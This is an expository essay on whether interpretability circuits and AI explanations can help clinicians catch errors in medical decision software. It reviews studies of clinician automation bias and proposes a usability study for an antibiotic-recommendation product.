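*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* starts from a dispute in which two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory accounts of how a network performed the same task. A third paper later found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared because of the methods used. The position paper proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, and turn the lessons into guidelines that they keep revising. It compares these guidelines to the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for gene-activity experiments.

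Its medical example is an imaginary audit of a circuit that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The auditors repeat the experiment with new prompts and get similar results. They check that the altered descriptions are realistic. Then they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent".

Suppose, for example, that restoring one component raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30%, but raises "non-urgent" from 20% to 40%. By the researchers' measure, the component supports an urgent response, but the model now favors "non-urgent". The auditors compare the two answers directly and find that several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect, so they reject the circuit for clinical use.

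The example shows that a repeatable experiment can still be wrong. It also fits Mahale's finding that the metric was the most influential choice. Critics might say that the field is too young for standards, and the paper responds by proposing minimal guidelines that it expects to change. That seems right for research, but a notified body needs to know which version of a guideline applied when the manufacturer filed.

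### What a standard would have to fix

Before a manufacturer could file a circuit for a medical device, a standard would need to settle at least these points:

1. **What the statement claims.** For Ruth's software, "recent trimethoprim counts against trimethoprim" would help an assessor more than the name of a layer. The rule for getting from circuit to statement should be fixed in advance, preferably as published code.
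2. **What the analyst compares.** The standard should say whether the altered record contains another antibiotic or none, and what replaces the ablated activity.
3. **How well the circuit must work.** The metric should compare the recommended drug with its main alternative, and a circuit that performs near chance should be ineligible. The test should use only the edges the manufacturer names. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that also keeping every other outgoing edge from the same components could inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.
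4. **How large the circuit may be.** Without a limit or a rule for choosing the size, two analysts can disagree simply because one kept more edges.
5. **Which patients and records to use.** These should include different writing styles and the groups for whom a mistake would be most dangerous, such as people with weak kidneys.
6. **How much variation is acceptable.** Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. The manufacturer should also report results for random circuits of the same size.

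Under Mahale's protocol, the manufacturer would declare every setting that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and report how many led to the filed statement. The regulator would not have to decide which settings were best. But a manufacturer could pass easily by declaring a narrow range, so the assessor or a standards body should set the range.

If every setting were fixed, analysts would agree but could still be wrong, as the heart-attack audit shows. Fixing every setting would also take a lot of computing. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of processor time on AI chips to extract their 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

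The manufacturer could avoid part of the problem by making a narrower claim in its filing. It could report that changing a specified activation in a specified way changed the recommendation in, say, 94 of 100 test records, while random changes of the same size did so in three. A second analyst with access to the model could repeat the same experiment. The result would still hold if she found another circuit, because the manufacturer would not have claimed that its circuit was the only one.

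## Whether explanations help clinicians catch software errors

A circuit may not help a doctor even if a second analyst can reproduce it. Criterion 4 assumes that a health professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on the software. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without an explanation, and counting how many follow it.

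### Biased models and their heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the best-known test of this kind and published it in JAMA in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, lab results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

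The first two cases had no AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. In the next six, a model estimated how likely each disease was, and in the last, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. According to the study's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a deliberately biased one. Each clinician encountered one of three biases. The biased model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, or heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or COPD if the X-ray had a particular filter applied.

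The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw the prediction alone. The Hospitalist reported these results:

| Condition | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | – | 73% |
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | 62% |
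| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | 64% |

Clinicians lost 9.1 points with the heat maps and 11.3 without them, and Jabbour said the maps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. Clinicians were accepting diagnoses that the biased model had wrongly suggested.

Jabbour's team had expected clinicians to notice the model's bias because its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of low bone density in patients over 80. To catch that error, a clinician had to know that the colours marked what the model had used, realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia, and discard the prediction. The map did not state the model's rule. A sentence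 such as "this model predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80" would have been much harder to miss. Each clinician also saw the biased model only three times, too few to notice the kind of pattern that auditors found in COVID-19 models.

The study used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better. The study is strong evidence against relying on heat maps to protect clinicians from a biased model, but weaker evidence about explanations in words.

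### Trust, agreement, accuracy and detection

Studies of explanations measure at least four different outcomes, and a good result on one can accompany a bad result on another.

*Trust* is clinicians' self-reported attitude to the software. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Ten measured how explanations affected attitudes such as trust, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. A fall can be a good result, as in two of the studies, where clinicians trusted the software less when it explained incorrect advice. Confidence is separate from trust. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers became more confident over three rounds of the same task, although adding explanations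 in the last round did not significantly change their trust or reliance.

*Agreement* is how often the clinician's answer matches the software's, so more agreement is an improvement only when the software is right. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), doctors judged 500 suggested diagnoses with explanations and then 500 without, and 473 of the diagnoses appeared in both sets. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors in this study agreed with the software more often when they saw explanations, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

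Jackson and colleagues' review includes 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved *accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct, in five of them, made no difference in six and reduced it in two. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports one of the better results. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, though 20 of them did worse with the explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

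*Detection*, how often clinicians reject wrong advice, is the outcome that matters most for Criterion 4. Only two of the 45 studies directly measured how often clinicians agreed with incorrect advice. In three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the software was wrong. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, though such a score can improve even if detection falls.

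Suppose, for example, that doctors use the antibiotic software for 100 patients like Ruth Ellison, and it suggests the right drug for 80 and the wrong one for 20. These invented figures show how many patients get the right drug in the end:

| Display | Software right (80 patients) | Software wrong (20 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Suggestion and explanation | 76 | 8 | 84 |

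The explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, because doctors accept more of the good suggestions. But they catch only 40% of the software's mistakes, down from 60%. Researchers who reported only accuracy would count this explanation as a success.

Whether it is a success depends on how often the software is wrong. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, the explanation changes accuracy by

0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.20 × w

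which is positive only while w is below one third. In a clinic where many patients have weak kidneys and the software handles them badly, the same explanation could make care worse. It could also do harm in the original group. Eight more patients benefit from good advice and four more get a wrong drug, so the explanation does more harm than good if following a bad suggestion is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a good one.

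### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

Wrong advice can strongly influence clinicians even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were always correct for the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

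Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

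Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Some of it may have arisen because the first group missed good advice in three cases. Comparison with a third group working without AI would have shown how much harm the bad advice did by itself.

### Reasoning, citations and confidence signals

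Written reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, although the confidence interval for the second comparison ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

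Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list, but not with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the diagnosis alone followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. The rates were much higher for those who saw the list, at 63.3% and 80.0%. Radiologists also accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained mistakes, so they don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely.

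GPT-4 also made slightly more correct diagnoses when it reasoned step by step, 16 out of 20 instead of 15. Each case counts for 5 percentage points of a radiologist's score, so the extra correct diagnosis may explain part of the gain. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong.

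*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's answers from the effect of its reasoning. In the study, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients, then saw ten diagnoses suggested by ChatGPT-o1, and finally read the model's reasoning. They could revise their answers each time. Their scores improved after they saw the list but not significantly further after they read the reasoning. When the correct disease was missing from the list, the reasoning did not reduce the harm. With only 140 cases assessed, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

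Citations are closer to what the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, because a doctor can read the source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

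Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results were very different depending on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's correct answer after starting with a wrong one | Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
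| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

These figures don't prove that the citations caused physicians to give up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, and physicians who were already partly persuaded may have judged the citations generously. The last column contains only 48 decisions. The study also had no group that saw answers without citations, and no group that only had a second chance to think.

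Still, Chanda and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. A guideline page might recommend nitrofurantoin for bladder infections in one paragraph and warn against it for people with weak kidneys in another. If Ruth's software showed only the first paragraph, her doctor could check the citation, find it accurate and prescribe the wrong drug.

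Warnings about particular cases may work better than reasons. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on three other language models' assessments. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

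The rating and the traffic light told physicians which cases to examine more carefully, much as the triage probe could, but did not explain the advice. The trial can't separate the effects of the case warnings and the benchmark figure, and its main result is a score for reasoning, not a count of the errors physicians caught. The warnings would also fail if the three other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, which was one of the worries at the MHRA workshop.

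The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis. Explanations increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. This somewhat supports Congress's decision to limit the exemption to software for health professionals.

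### What clinicians have not yet been shown

None of these studies showed clinicians a sparse autoencoder's features or a traced circuit, and neither did the prostate or pre-eclampsia research.

A feature named "old age" might have alerted more clinicians to the bias in Jabbour's pneumonia model than a coloured patch over a bone did. But an explanation that begins "inside the model, we found" might also impress doctors more than a citation would. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

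### A usability study for Criterion 4

The FDA has set no pass mark for usability tests, so the numbers in the proposal below are suggestions. The proposal uses Ruth's antibiotic software because a doctor treating a bladder infection usually has time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The participants should be the doctors and nurses named in the product's labelling, with a mix of experience, and none of them should have helped to develop it. They should receive only the training that ordinary customers would get. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four displays:

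1. The suggested drug alone.
2. The suggestion with its guideline, the patient data used, any missing data, the software's tested accuracy, and the facts that changed the suggestion when developers altered them and reran the software.
3. Display 2 with a sentence based on tested evidence from inside the model, such as "The software treated the recent trimethoprim as a sign of resistance."
4. Display 2 with a similar sentence taken from another patient's case.

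Comparing displays 2 and 3 would show whether internal evidence adds anything to information that is easier to obtain. Comparing displays 3 and 4 would show whether clinicians respond to the sentence's content or only to its presence. The false sentences have a precedent in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), in which researchers shuffled the factors and contributions in explanations for ten cases without telling clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

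Each participant would see 16 cases, four of them with a wrong suggestion. The first few suggestions should be right, because people who use a real product will usually have seen it work. The errors should come from a larger pool, so that the result doesn't depend on four particular cases, and should include several kinds:

- The software cites an old edition of a guideline that has since changed.
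- The kidney result is missing, and the software suggests nitrofurantoin anyway.
- The software counts a three-year-old prescription as recent.
- The software assumes resistance to trimethoprim, although a laboratory test on file shows that the drug would work.

A careful clinician could catch each of these from the screen and the record. Display 3 has the best chance of helping with the last one, because its sentence gives the doctor a claim to compare with the laboratory test. The study can't test whether clinicians notice when a medically sensible explanation misrepresents the model, because nothing in the record would reveal the misrepresentation.

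Participants would have four minutes for each case, or whatever time the researchers observe in real clinics. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes, which is generous for a busy practice. Participants would write down what was wrong with each suggestion they reject, so that a lucky guess does not count as a review. The researchers would ask about trust separately and not use the answers to decide whether the product passes.

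The number of participants depends on the improvement the study needs to detect. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study resisted wrong advice about 65% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%, each display needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.15² ≈ 135

decisions about wrong suggestions, where 7.84 is the standard multiplier for that chance and a 5% significance level. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the study needs more of them. If the correlation is 0.2, the total rises by 60% to 216 decisions, or 54 clinicians per display and 216 altogether. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than twice that number.

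A reasonable pass mark would have three parts. Clinicians should reject at least 80% of the wrong suggestions for a valid reason, with the lower bound of the confidence interval above 70%. They should accept at least 90% of the right ones, because a display could otherwise pass by making them suspicious of everything. They should also catch at least 60% of each type of error, so that a high score on errors involving old guidelines can't make up for a low score on errors involving kidney function.

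If display 2 passes and display 3 does no better, the maker has good evidence for Criterion 4 without showing clinicians anything from inside the model. If display 4 does as well as display 3, the sentence does not help clinicians review anything, and the maker should remove it.

Participants would probably be more alert than they are at work, because they would know they were being studied and a quarter of the suggestions would be wrong. Only two of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinics. A pass would show that clinicians can review the basis for the software's suggestions, which is roughly what Criterion 4 requires the maker to intend. To find out whether they do so at work, the maker would have to record how often they override wrong suggestions once the product is in use.
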